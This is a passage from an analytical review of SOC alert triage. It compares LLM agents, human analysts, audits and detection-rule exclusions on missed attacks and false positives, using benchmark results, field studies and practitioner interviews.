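Of the other five alerts, three came from a scan of network services and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights, a much more serious step. AIDA and Direct-Prompt each caught one of the five. Five alerts are too few to rank the two methods, but AIDA's whole improvement was on the repetitive scanning alerts.

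A simple filter would have outperformed every agent in the test. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample, so escalating only the alerts from those rules would have produced five misses and no false positives. That filter would be unsuitable for most real networks, where ordinary visitors also cause web-server errors. The agents didn't know about the shortcut, so their failures are still informative, but their scores are a poor guide to how they would perform in a working SOC.

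AIDA's results were more encouraging on a second recording, which contained an attack involving password cracking, remote commands and data theft. Only 20 of the 337 sampled alerts came from the attack. AIDA missed one of those 20 and raised two false positives.

### Why other tests give different scores

Two other papers from 2026 report much better recall than the five original agents achieved. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, which includes 135 network alerts, 55 true and 80 false. With each alert, the agent receives a recording of network traffic to examine. *SIR-Bench*, from researchers at Amazon Web Services, has 794 cases, 475 of them attacks. The cases replay patterns from past incidents in cloud accounts.

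| Test | System | Attacks as share of alerts | Recall | False positives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | Direct-Prompt, GPT-4.1 | 18% | 59.6% | 99.9% |
| ALERT-BENCH | AIDA, GPT-4.1 | 18% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| SIABench | GPT-5 | 41% | 94.5% | 100% |
| SIABench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41% | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| SIABench | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 41% | 92.7% | 85.0% |
| SIABench | GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 85.5% | 57.5% |
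| SIR-Bench | Unnamed model | 60% | 97.1% | 73.4% |

One reason for the differences is that SIABench gives the agent the relevant traffic, so the agent can't fail by searching in the wrong place. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Direct-Prompt still dismissed 27.6% of attack alerts after finding records.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. On SIABench, GPT-5 rejected all 80 false alerts, while GPT-4o-mini rejected only 46. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with other models on the 300 alerts, Gemma4 31B missed no attack alerts but raised 31 false positives, and Llama 3.1 8B missed over 90% of the attack alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1.

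The type of attack and the available logs also affect the scores. The agent in *SIR-Bench* rejected 82.7% of false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. The logs it used covered actions in a cloud account but little of what happened inside a machine, so it often lacked the evidence to establish that a file was harmless. It still caught 96.3% of the real malicious-file attacks. When evidence was lacking, this agent tended to escalate, which led to false positives, whereas the five agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to dismiss alerts, which led to missed attacks.

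All three tests contain a much larger share of attacks than many real alert queues. Suppose 1% of 10,000 alerts were real and each system kept its error rates. AIDA would forward about 97 real alerts and 116 false ones, while the agent in SIR-Bench would forward about 97 real alerts and 2,600 false ones. GPT-5 correctly classified all 80 false alerts in its test, but that result is consistent with a false positive rate as high as 4%, or about 400 false positives in this queue. Although all three systems have a recall of about 95% or more, the people who receive their alerts would have very different numbers of false ones to review.

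The tests also use fairly old models. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet later that year. Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. In a separate part of SIABench, where agents answer detailed questions about real incidents, GPT-4o averaged 58% per incident, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 81% and 82%. The scores in the table therefore probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. A correct verdict is also easier than a complete investigation. The best model answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents.

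### Where the human comparison comes from

The agent in *SIR-Bench* appears to beat the paper's rule of thumb for tier 2 analysts (85–90% detection and 70–80% rejection), but the paper gives no citation, number of analysts or method for those ranges. It also reports a combined score of 0.942 for the agent and 0.86 for people. The 0.86 is what the scoring formula gives for the midpoints of the two ranges, so it adds no further evidence.

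The figure of 85–90% for attacks caught by analysts is especially hard to interpret. To calculate it, a SOC has to know how many attacks its analysts dismissed, and it usually finds those only by accident or through a separate audit. The range therefore can't establish that the agent detects more attacks than analysts do, though it may be a reasonable guess by experienced people.

The agent's reported rejection rate of 73.4% also does not match its rates for the four types of incident, which imply that it rejected about 219 of the 319 false alarms, or 69%. At 69%, the agent would fall just below the human range for false positives instead of inside it.

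### Weaker evidence from simulated and staged teams

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested a team of language-model agents on investigations collected from working SOCs. Separate agents choose the type of investigation, gather evidence and combine the results. The reported false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. But the researchers say they calculated this rate on alerts the system had judged non-actionable, meaning that nobody needed to respond. Taken literally, this means the rate counts misses rather than false positives. They don't report recall, so it isn't clear which type of error fell. The combined F1 score for actionable alerts rose from 0.66 to 0.78, so the team was probably better overall. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company.

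The larger experiment in *ContextBuddy* also used simulated analysts. These programs learned by trial and reward which groups of features to request about an alert, and a standard classifier then made the decision. On one dataset, the assistant's suggestions reduced false positives by 35–80% and corrected some misses. This shows that well-chosen extra data can improve a classifier's decisions. The experiment can't show how a tired or overly trusting person would use the suggestions, because the simulated analysts accepted one whenever it made the classifier more confident.

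In war games run by Mohsin and colleagues at a simulated shipping port, ten human defenders worked with an AI assistant called CyberAlly against four attackers. The researchers report that AI triage "halved false positives from 70% to 35%", but they had no comparison group and give no alert counts or miss rate. If the percentages are shares of alerts, triage could have reduced a queue of 30 real alerts and 70 false ones to 35% false by keeping all the real alerts and 16 false ones. It could also have done so by keeping eight false alerts and only 15 real ones, which would mean missing half the real alerts.

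Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) first described the assistant in *CyberAlly*. They report that its alert filter had a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 96.8%, and that both rose above 99.9% when they gave malicious examples ten times the weight. Giving attacks more weight raises precision even if the filter is no better, just as a higher base rate does. The filter discards whatever it judges benign, so the defenders wouldn't normally have seen the attacks it missed.

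### A second machine reader instead of a person

AIDA's Judge removed 31 of the Strategist's 43 false positives and kept every real attack alert that the Strategist had escalated. In the phishing trial, analysts checking malicious verdicts removed fewer than half of the false positives and dismissed some real attacks. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a separate machine reviewer looks like a serious alternative to a person for removing false positives.

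The case is much weaker for misses, because the Judge corrected none of the Strategist's seven. Seven is a small sample, but other results also suggest that automated agents tend to miss the same attacks. All five of the original agents missed the same 26 attack alerts, almost three times the about nine expected if their errors were independent. Escalating every alert that any of the five escalated would have reduced misses to those 26 but resulted in 143 false positives.

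Those agents all used one model, but pairing models from different developers would have caught at most one more attack than either model alone when GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B each ran AIDA on the 300 alerts. The two models made the same number of errors of each type and disagreed on only two alerts. Each missed four attack alerts, and at least three of those were the same.

Machine reviewers may also rely too heavily on reports that nothing is wrong. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), language models looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. False notes that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often prompted the model to look for the check and find it. Wrong "harmless"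 verdicts likewise swayed the analysts in the phishing trial more than wrong "malicious" ones. If the pattern holds for alerts, a second model that is given the first one's verdict will be worse at catching missed attacks than false alarms.

Telling the models to be more careful didn't reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new code. Checking each note in a separate step before the model used it raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

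A person could still do better by knowing something that isn't in the logs. Three of AIDA's seven misses were alerts whose log lines matched those of harmless alerts except for details such as the time. Someone who knew what work was planned that day might have told them apart. But Tsegai and colleagues point out that an agent could also look up approved maintenance, account roles and the purpose of each machine. People would then have an advantage only where nobody has written down the relevant facts.

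Even with such knowledge, a person checking AIDA might do more harm than good on a test like this one. An analyst who confirms 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones, as in the earlier calculations, would remove about 11 false positives from the 230 alerts that AIDA escalated, but would also dismiss about 22 real attack alerts. Checking the 1,017 alerts that AIDA dismissed would create about 50 false positives, and there would be only seven missed attack alerts to find. Checking the alerts that Direct-Prompt dismissed would create about as many false positives, but there would be 91 missed attack alerts to find.

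Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. This is sensible because the strongest results come from a few recorded attacks and don't hold for some of the rarest alerts. Adding a person would not necessarily fix those failures. To find out, researchers would have to give analysts the alerts that a system like AIDA had dismissed, with the same search tools, and count how many attacks they caught and how many harmless alerts they escalated.

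## Measurements from working security operations centres

Working security operations centres produce good figures on how many alerts arrive and how quickly people close them, but much weaker ones on how many attacks they miss. A centre finds out that an alert was real only if someone investigates it or the attack comes to light in another way, whereas researchers who replay a recorded attack know which alerts came from it.

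### Four years of alerts at one SOC

The most detailed count comes from the Illinois supercomputing centre that suffered the database break-in. Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that its network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022. Until August 2020, the nine-person SOC received an average of about 134,700 a day. From December 2020, after the centre had installed the router that blocks suspicious addresses, the average was about 25,000. The router doesn't explain the whole drop, because mass scanning by a botnet had inflated the 2018 figures and the SOC had also improved its rules.

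The router handled 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day for people. If all nine team members had spent an eight-hour shift every day on nothing but these alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each one, so they must have dealt with most of them in bulk or not at all.

Yang and colleagues worked out what had caused the alerts in the later period:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
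|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% figure, which other papers often quote, depends heavily on one incident. The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and the database break-in accounted for 1,101 of them. If that intruder had triggered no more alerts after getting in, the share would have been about one in a million. The figure also assumes that none of the unknown alerts came from a successful attack, and Yang and colleagues say that some might have. If one in 3,000 of the unknown alerts did, the number of real attack alerts would double.

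The counts also give a rare measurement of false positives in a fully automated system. Of the 6.5 million alerts the router handled, about 2.5 million (39%) were benign triggers. Some came from security companies that the SOC had hired to test its defences, so blocking them may have done little harm. The most persistent supposed attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router.

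To count missed attacks, Yang and colleagues compared the alerts with reports on 11 successful attacks. The network monitor had detected seven, users noticed two of the others, and other people or tools found the remaining two. The monitor's recall was therefore 64% (rough 95% interval 35% to 85%), not counting any attacks that nobody discovered. In the four attacks it missed, the intruders had used compromised accounts for things like stealing a few documents or sending a small number of phishing emails. Better triage would not have caught these four, because the monitor had not detected them in the first place.

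Staffing also affected how long attacks went unnoticed. The SOC operates around the clock, but fewer people are available at night and at weekends. In the centre's records going back to 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. It discovered the most attacks on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays.

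### Software that learns which alerts to close

Sophos, which runs SOCs for other organisations, has automated some of its triage. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. It looks up how often analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and for all customers. Alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour or involve the same user or machine. A model trained on past decisions combines these rates with a measure of how unusual the alert is for that customer to produce a score. AACT closes alerts that score below a cut-off and sends the rest to analysts in order of priority.

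Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To estimate its errors, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. From that sample, Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%. Elsewhere in the paper, this term means the share of alerts deserving investigation that the software closes. If it means the same here, recall would be 98.6%.

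A small error rate can still mean many wrongly closed alerts. In another six-month dataset from the same company, analysts investigated 13% of alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts needed investigation, AACT would have wrongly closed about 5,700 of them, or about 220 a week. Turcotte and colleagues put the figure at less than one a week for each customer. Most of these closures did no lasting damage, because another alert about the same event got through. The researchers know of only two exceptions in the six months.

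The 1.36% figure mainly measures how often AACT and the analysts disagree, because the analysts' decisions define the truth. AACT's closure counts as an error if an analyst would have investigated the alert, so when both dismiss a real attack, the closure counts as correct. Such shared errors are especially likely because AACT learned what to dismiss from the same team. An analyst can also make AACT look worse by needlessly investigating a harmless alert. Customers correct many wrong labels, but they are much less likely to notice an attack that both AACT and the analysts dismissed.

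Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether AACT increased total misses. Suppose analysts would have caught 90% of real alerts in the full queue. They would then have to catch 91.2% of those in the shorter queue to make up for AACT's errors. That seems achievable, because the shorter queue has 61% fewer alerts and real ones are about two and a half times as common in it. Turcotte and colleagues argue similarly that the rate is acceptable because people mislabel more alerts when they have more to triage. But they don't report how often Sophos's analysts were wrong with either queue.

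AACT's results were very different on a public dataset of simulated attacks, where it removed 95% of alerts but missed 9% of the malicious ones. A simple rule based on how often each type of alert had been malicious in the past did almost as well, missing 12%. The public alerts were much more repetitive than those at Sophos, which had already been through several filters. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles* reports a 2026 talk in which Labrèche criticised research on alert fatigue for using datasets that are too small and too often limited to intrusion-detection alerts.

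### How analysts reach their verdicts

If analysts' verdicts are used as ground truth, their accuracy matters. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC to judge six cases based on real alarms from that SOC. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who explained a case correctly.

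The researchers chose the cases to vary in difficulty, so analysts may do better or worse than 83% on an ordinary day. The gap between verdicts and explanations is probably more important, because an analyst who correctly dismisses a harmless alert for the wrong reason may later dismiss an attack for the same reason, or write that reason into a rule.

Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, studied how junior analysts gather evidence at a commercial SOC that monitors a university and many smaller organisations. Its tier 1 analysts were interns from a cybersecurity master's programme, each with about three months' experience. Real attacks were too rare to wait for, so the researchers replayed ten recorded attacks into the SOC's systems, which produced 22 alerts, and added 178 ordinary alerts. Five analysts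 thought aloud as they worked. Each alert went to two of them, making 400 investigations in total.

The researchers noted whether each analyst had considered four kinds of information:

| Information | Attack alerts | Other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule detects and whether it matters here | 80% | 49% |
| Related or earlier alerts | 50% | 48% |
| What the affected machine was doing | 98% | 97% |
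| Evidence about the attack or attacker | 89% | 54% |

The analysts took a median of eight steps on attack alerts and four on the others. Stopping early often makes sense. In 24 investigations, for example, an analyst dismissed an alert because the web server had returned a "404", meaning the requested page didn't exist. But analysts also relied heavily on memory. They often remarked that an alert was common, but they searched the system only once to see how often an alert had fired before.

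About a year later, four other interns investigated 18 of the same alerts using a support tool that Kersten and colleagues had built. The tool listed the four kinds of information, filled in some of the answers and ran searches for others. All four interns now checked what the rule detected, and they looked at related alerts in 89% of the 36 investigations. The median number of steps fell from eight to 5.5 for attack alerts but didn't change significantly for the others, where the interns sometimes kept looking after they had enough evidence to dismiss an alert.

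Although the researchers knew which alerts came from the replayed attacks, they didn't report how often either group was right. They cite their own earlier experiment, in which following the same four steps raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. With that increase, someone who was right 75% of the time would be right 89% of the time. The figure doesn't show whether the improvement came from fewer misses or fewer false positives. The comparison of the two groups of interns is also weaker than a randomised one.

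### Faster resolution with Copilot

Most SOCs find speed easier to measure than accuracy. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compares 89 organisations that had started using Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, using Microsoft's records of 95,522 incidents over six months in 2024. In the third month after adoption, Copilot users resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). They were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but neither difference was significant.

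Resolution time ran from when an analyst opened an incident until someone marked it resolved. An analyst who correctly contains an attack after an hour of investigation therefore records a longer time than one who reads a misleading summary and closes the same incident as a false positive after ten minutes. So resolution times could fall because analysts understand incidents sooner or because they check less. The phishing trial gives some reason to worry that they check less, since people who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were more likely to accept it.

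The main analysis also left out incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably excluded many serious intrusions. Raising the limit to two days made little difference to the Copilot result, but two days is still short for a breach. Yang and colleagues found that investigating a successful attack at the Illinois centre took 53 days on average.

Bono and colleagues acknowledge that Copilot may not have caused the improvement. For example, an organisation that buys Copilot may also have just received a bigger security budget and hired more analysts. The researchers don't claim to have measured accuracy. Measuring it would require knowing which closed incidents were real attacks, and Microsoft's records show only when someone closed them.

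### Auditing closed alerts

SOCs rarely reopen closed alerts, so they usually discover a false dismissal only when the attack does visible damage or someone outside the team reports it.

The obvious remedy is to pick closed alerts at random and have someone investigate them properly. Suppose a share $p$ of closed alerts really came from attacks. The chance that $n$ random alerts include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. If an audit finds no misses, the largest value of $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves

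$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The Illinois router left about eight million alerts for people to review over 578 days. If the team had closed all of them and an audit of a sample had found no missed attacks, the following numbers of attacks could still have been missed, depending on the size of the sample.

| Alerts checked, all harmless | Largest plausible share of misses | Misses among 8 million closed alerts |
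|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 80,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 800 |

At this centre, finding no missed attacks in an audit of 300 alerts would have been very weak evidence that the team was catching them. Even if the team had dismissed all 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, a random sample of 300 would have contained none of them about 96% of the time. A sample of 30,000 would almost certainly have included some, but checking that many at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which is well over a year of one person's work.

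Random sampling is also much more likely to find attacks that raise many alerts than attacks that raise few. One of the centre's three attacks in this period, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, raised a single alert. A random sample of 30,000 alerts would have had about a 0.4% chance of including it.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every attack. If the auditor catches only 54% of them, the share of planted misses that analysts caught in the phishing trial, 300 checks that find no missed attacks rule out only a miss share above about 1.8%. The auditor should therefore have more time and evidence than the original analyst, and preferably shouldn't know the original verdict.

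Sophos's sampling of AACT's closures is an example of such an audit. It draws equally from each category of alert so that common ones don't dominate the sample. This helps find problems with rare alerts, but an overall error rate must then be weighted by how common each category is. For example, an auditor might check 500 of 99,000 closed alerts of a common type and 500 of 1,000 of a rare type, and find five misses, all of the rare type. The raw miss rate in the sample is 0.5%, but the estimate for all closed alerts is about 0.01%, or ten in 100,000. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether they made this adjustment or how many alerts they sampled, so it's hard to know how precise their 1.36% is.

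A SOC can also measure recall by planting known attacks, as in a reliance drill, which takes less work than random audits. If a team catches all of 300 planted attacks, its recall on attacks of that kind is probably at least 99%, however rare real attacks are. Kersten and colleagues showed that researchers can replay attacks into a SOC's own systems without attacking any real machine. But this method measures recall only on attacks that somebody thought to plant, so a SOC would do well to run random audits too, to look for attacks it doesn't know about.

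### When a verdict changes the software

In the simulated SOC with adaptive deferral, the software reused analysts' past verdicts, so one wrongly dismissed alert could lead to many missed attacks. In many real SOCs, analysts' decisions also change what the software does next.

Detection software can learn from analysts' labels. An early example is AI2, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company PatternEx described in 2016. The system showed analysts the most unusual events it had found, and their labels trained a model that helped choose which events they saw next. Software can learn unwritten local facts this way, such as which odd-looking activity is normal for a particular company. However, it gets no labels for events it never shows analysts, so it can keep missing an attack that looks ordinary.

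Newer systems try to select the most useful alerts for analysts to label. Ndichu and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation in which choosing the alerts that mattered most to the software's decisions made analysts' labels about three times as efficient. This saves time but probably leaves fewer labels on alerts that the software confidently dismisses, so analysts still need to label a random sample of those.

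AACT learns from the labels analysts give to alerts, and its information on their decisions is never more than five minutes old. It can therefore react quickly when a type of alert starts to turn out malicious, but it reacts just as quickly to analysts' mistakes. Both of the incidents it is known to have missed resulted from wrong labels. Customers usually report such labels before Sophos next trains the model, but in the meantime the labels lower the scores of similar alerts. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to labels on which several analysts agree. Wei and colleagues add that systems of this kind can cope badly with new patterns and need a well-maintained history.

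Sophos also keeps AACT from learning from its own decisions. It removes from the training data any alerts that AACT closed, and relies on the held-back sample to see how analysts would have handled such alerts. Otherwise, AACT could learn to treat alerts as harmless only because it had dismissed similar ones before.

### Exclusions in detection rules

Analysts can also change the detector by hand. If a rule keeps firing on a company's backup software, for instance, they can add an exclusion for that program. This prevents the same false positive from recurring, but the rule will also miss any attack that matches the exclusion.

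Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked exclusions over time in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Over nine years, its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. About half of the removals came within six months, and hardly any came after two years.

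Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a plausible reason. People usually review a rule because it has fired, and an exclusion stops it from firing on the excluded activity, so nothing prompts anyone to check whether the exclusion still makes sense. The importance of the rule didn't seem to matter either. Among rules that were the only ones in the collection covering a particular attack technique, 89% of exclusions were still in force at the end of the study, compared with 86% for techniques that more than one rule covered.

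One of the rules detects programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies of files. Backup software does this, but so does ransomware just before it encrypts a disk. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded every program in the "Program Files" folders and left a comment telling users to replace the exclusion with the exact applications they use. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later. An attacker with the administrator rights needed to put a program in those folders can avoid this alert.

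An attacker could exploit about 64% of the exclusions based on file locations without administrator rights, because they apply to any program with the right name or in a folder that ordinary users can write to. The rules are public, so the attacker can also look up which names to use.

The study shows that exclusions keep affecting detection long after anyone is likely to be thinking about them, but their persistence isn't evidence that they are mistakes. If a company uses the same backup software for ten years, its exclusion should probably last as long. Suppose an exclusion prevents 200 false positives a year, a miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attack will match the exclusion. The expected harm is equivalent to 100 false positives a year, so the exclusion is worthwhile. If attackers learn about it and the chance rises to 5%, the expected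 harm rises to 500 false positives a year. The exclusion is then no longer worthwhile, but analysts can't tell, because it still suppresses the alerts that would show them the change.

The study can't show how many attacks exclusions have hidden, because Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined the text of the rules, not alerts from organisations that run them. A SOC may have edited the public rules, added its own exclusions or installed another tool that would catch the same attack. The counts are also approximate. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 83% of the changes their program had identified as new exclusions were correctly identified, which would reduce the count from 1,642 to about 1,360. Similar errors affect the count of withdrawals, so the ratio between the two counts is probably more reliable than either count.

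Analysts' changes can also reduce misses. After the network monitor at the Illinois centre failed to detect an intruder mining cryptocurrency, the SOC wrote a rule for that behaviour, and the rule later caught the internal user doing the same thing. But a missed attack leads to a new rule only if somebody discovers it, whereas false positives put constant pressure on analysts to add exclusions. Over time, this imbalance could push a detector towards fewer false positives and more misses, even if each exclusion seemed sensible when added.

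To find out whether that happens in practice, a SOC could log the events that its exclusions suppress, while still keeping them out of the alert queue. It could then count the false positives that each exclusion prevents and audit a sample of the suppressed events for attacks. The audit could start with file-location exclusions that are both broad and open to an attacker without special rights. These make up about 12% of the file-location exclusions in Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's results.

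## What practitioners report and what breach investigations found

Most beliefs about human checking come from analysts' own accounts and breach investigations. Both describe real work in detail, but they cover very different parts of it.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study comes from a lead analyst at a British security company, who estimated in an interview that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and said the team still had to look at them. Estimates varied a lot in the researchers' earlier online survey of 20 practitioners, where one person said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat and another said 50 in 200.

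Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This is plausible but loosely supported, because the 99% came from one company and the clearest statement that benign triggers dominate came from an incident responder at another, in Bulgaria. Researchers did count alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre, and found that about half were benign triggers and about a quarter were failed attacks.

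The interviews are more useful on how people recognise a harmless alert. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another analyst had learned to check where customers were based, because having no traffic on a Friday is normal in some countries. In both cases, analysts needed information from outside the alert. They can't always get such information, because some customers' network diagrams are classified, and a SOC that works for other organisations sees only the logs they agree to share.

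Contracts also affect which errors analysts make. Five of the seven SOCs monitored other organisations' networks, and several interviewees described pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. These analysts bear much of the blame for a missed attack, while the customer does most of the work caused by a false positive. The same person might therefore escalate more alerts at a contractor than in an in-house team, despite being equally good at recognising attacks in both jobs.

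The online survey also asked about misses. These are four of its ten statements, slightly reworded:

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| My tools often produce false positives | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| My tools often miss attacks | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Analysts can detect anomalies that automated systems miss | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Detection and first analysis need a person | 18 | 0 | 2 |

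Practitioners were fairly sure about false positives, which they deal with on every shift. They were split on missed attacks, and almost half gave no opinion, which makes the third row hard to interpret. Most believed that people catch attacks that software misses, but few seemed to know how many it misses, and nobody asked how often analysts dismiss real attacks.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

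Only two of those 20 people used security tools based on machine learning. Four years later, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). All 25 had used large language models. They included seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three "red teamers", who attack their own organisation to test its defences.

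The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Each person listed possible uses for language models in a SOC and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew a flowchart of their ideal workflow and argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks the researchers had chosen: hallucination (a model making things up), over-reliance, bias, data leaks and a decline in the model's performance over time.

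Participants were most willing to delegate reading and writing to models. They used them to draft incident reports, summarise threat news, train new staff and explain logs from unfamiliar equipment. Most rejected them for core decisions. One red teamer said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." For triage, participants thought a model with access to past alerts could be useful, but a majority wanted it to assist an analyst rather than replace one.

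A minority of practitioners would trust a model to decide on its own. One analyst argued that acting too late is a greater risk than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible travel" alerts, the same type that students sorted in the false-alarm experiment. At another SOC, a model examined more than 300 emails that had got past the spam filter, and the analyst who described it was pleasantly surprised by the results. Because the filter had already cleared these emails, any malicious ones the model caught would reduce misses. None of these practitioners' reports includes an error rate.

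Participants in almost all the interviews rated over-reliance as the highest risk, ahead of hallucination. They feared it mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer could let an attack through. The security chief with the automated travel alerts described the change as going from "chasing ghosts" to "missed attacks."

Ranking the two risks is a little artificial, because this kind of miss happens only when the software calls an attack harmless and a person accepts that verdict. If the software misses 5% of attacks and people accept half of those verdicts, 2.5% of attacks get through this way. If a better model misses only 1% and people accept 90% of those verdicts, the figure falls to 0.9%, even though people over-rely on the software much more. One engineer said that over-reliance wouldn't matter if the model never made errors.

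It's also unclear how much practitioners' worries have changed. Alahmadi and colleagues asked mostly about the quality of alarms, and heard about false positives. Thurner and colleagues asked about language models and included over-reliance in the list of risks for participants to rate. The two studies had different participants from different SOCs, and those in the later study had volunteered to talk about language models. Worrying about over-reliance is reasonable, since analysts in the phishing trial missed far more planted attacks when they could see a wrong "harmless" verdict. But the two studies can't show that missed attacks have become more common, or even that the same people would have answered differently four years earlier.

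Participants said that checking weakens because of inexperience, time pressure, fatigue, persuasive explanations and a reduced sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager described a gradual process in which a model works well, someone skips a review because it's easier, and then keeps skipping it until the model is making decisions nobody had agreed to hand over. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. The true number may well be higher, because people have a reason not to admit this to an interviewer.

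Most participants wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final decision to people. A more sensitive detector followed by human review can produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than a stricter detector. But it also gives analysts more alerts to read, and the same participants listed heavy workloads and fatigue as causes of over-reliance. Some also said that only experts reliably notice a model's mistakes, although models are supposed to help junior staff the most.

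### What analysts ask a language model

Usage logs avoid some of the problems with interviews. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which runs SOCs for other organisations, and mostly asked for help understanding evidence or improving their writing. About 31% of the queries were about what a command does, according to Thurner and colleagues' summary. Only 4% asked for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*.

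Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept the important decisions for themselves, but the set-up made it difficult to do otherwise. The model had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company rules banned analysts from giving it confidential data. It couldn't look up related alerts or find out what a machine was for, so it was poorly placed to judge whether an alert was real. Analysts might make very different requests of an agent that can search the logs itself.

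The model's explanation can also decide the verdict. Suppose an analyst asks what a suspicious command does, the model wrongly describes it as routine maintenance, and the analyst closes the alert. The model's mistake would have caused the miss, but the log would show that the analyst asked for information and made their own decision. Singh and colleagues studied what the analysts asked, and didn't check whether the model's answers were right or what happened to the alerts.

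Use was also light, averaging about ten queries a day across all 45 people, and a few enthusiasts sent a large share of them. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian research agency that analysed the data, describes most of the questions as routine and low-risk. The trial therefore shows how some volunteers used an early chatbot alongside their normal work, but provides little evidence about the verdicts they reached without it.

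Public discussions suggest a similar preference. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 892 posts from three Reddit cybersecurity forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters most often described language models as an aid to decisions, less often as part of a triage process with human review, and only rarely as fully autonomous. They linked products built for security to autonomous triage more often than they did general chatbots, so the pattern may change as SOCs buy more of these products. Nath and colleagues couldn't verify the posters' jobs.

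### Alerts that nobody investigates

A person can't correct a verdict on an alert that they never read, so the share of alerts left uninvestigated matters a great deal. Vendors often publish estimates of it, but the estimates disagree:

| Survey | Share of alerts not investigated |
|---|---|
| Prophet Security, 250 people, 2026 | 28% |
| SANS Institute, 2025, as cited in a sponsored paper | Nearly half |
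| Crogl, 2026 | 63% |

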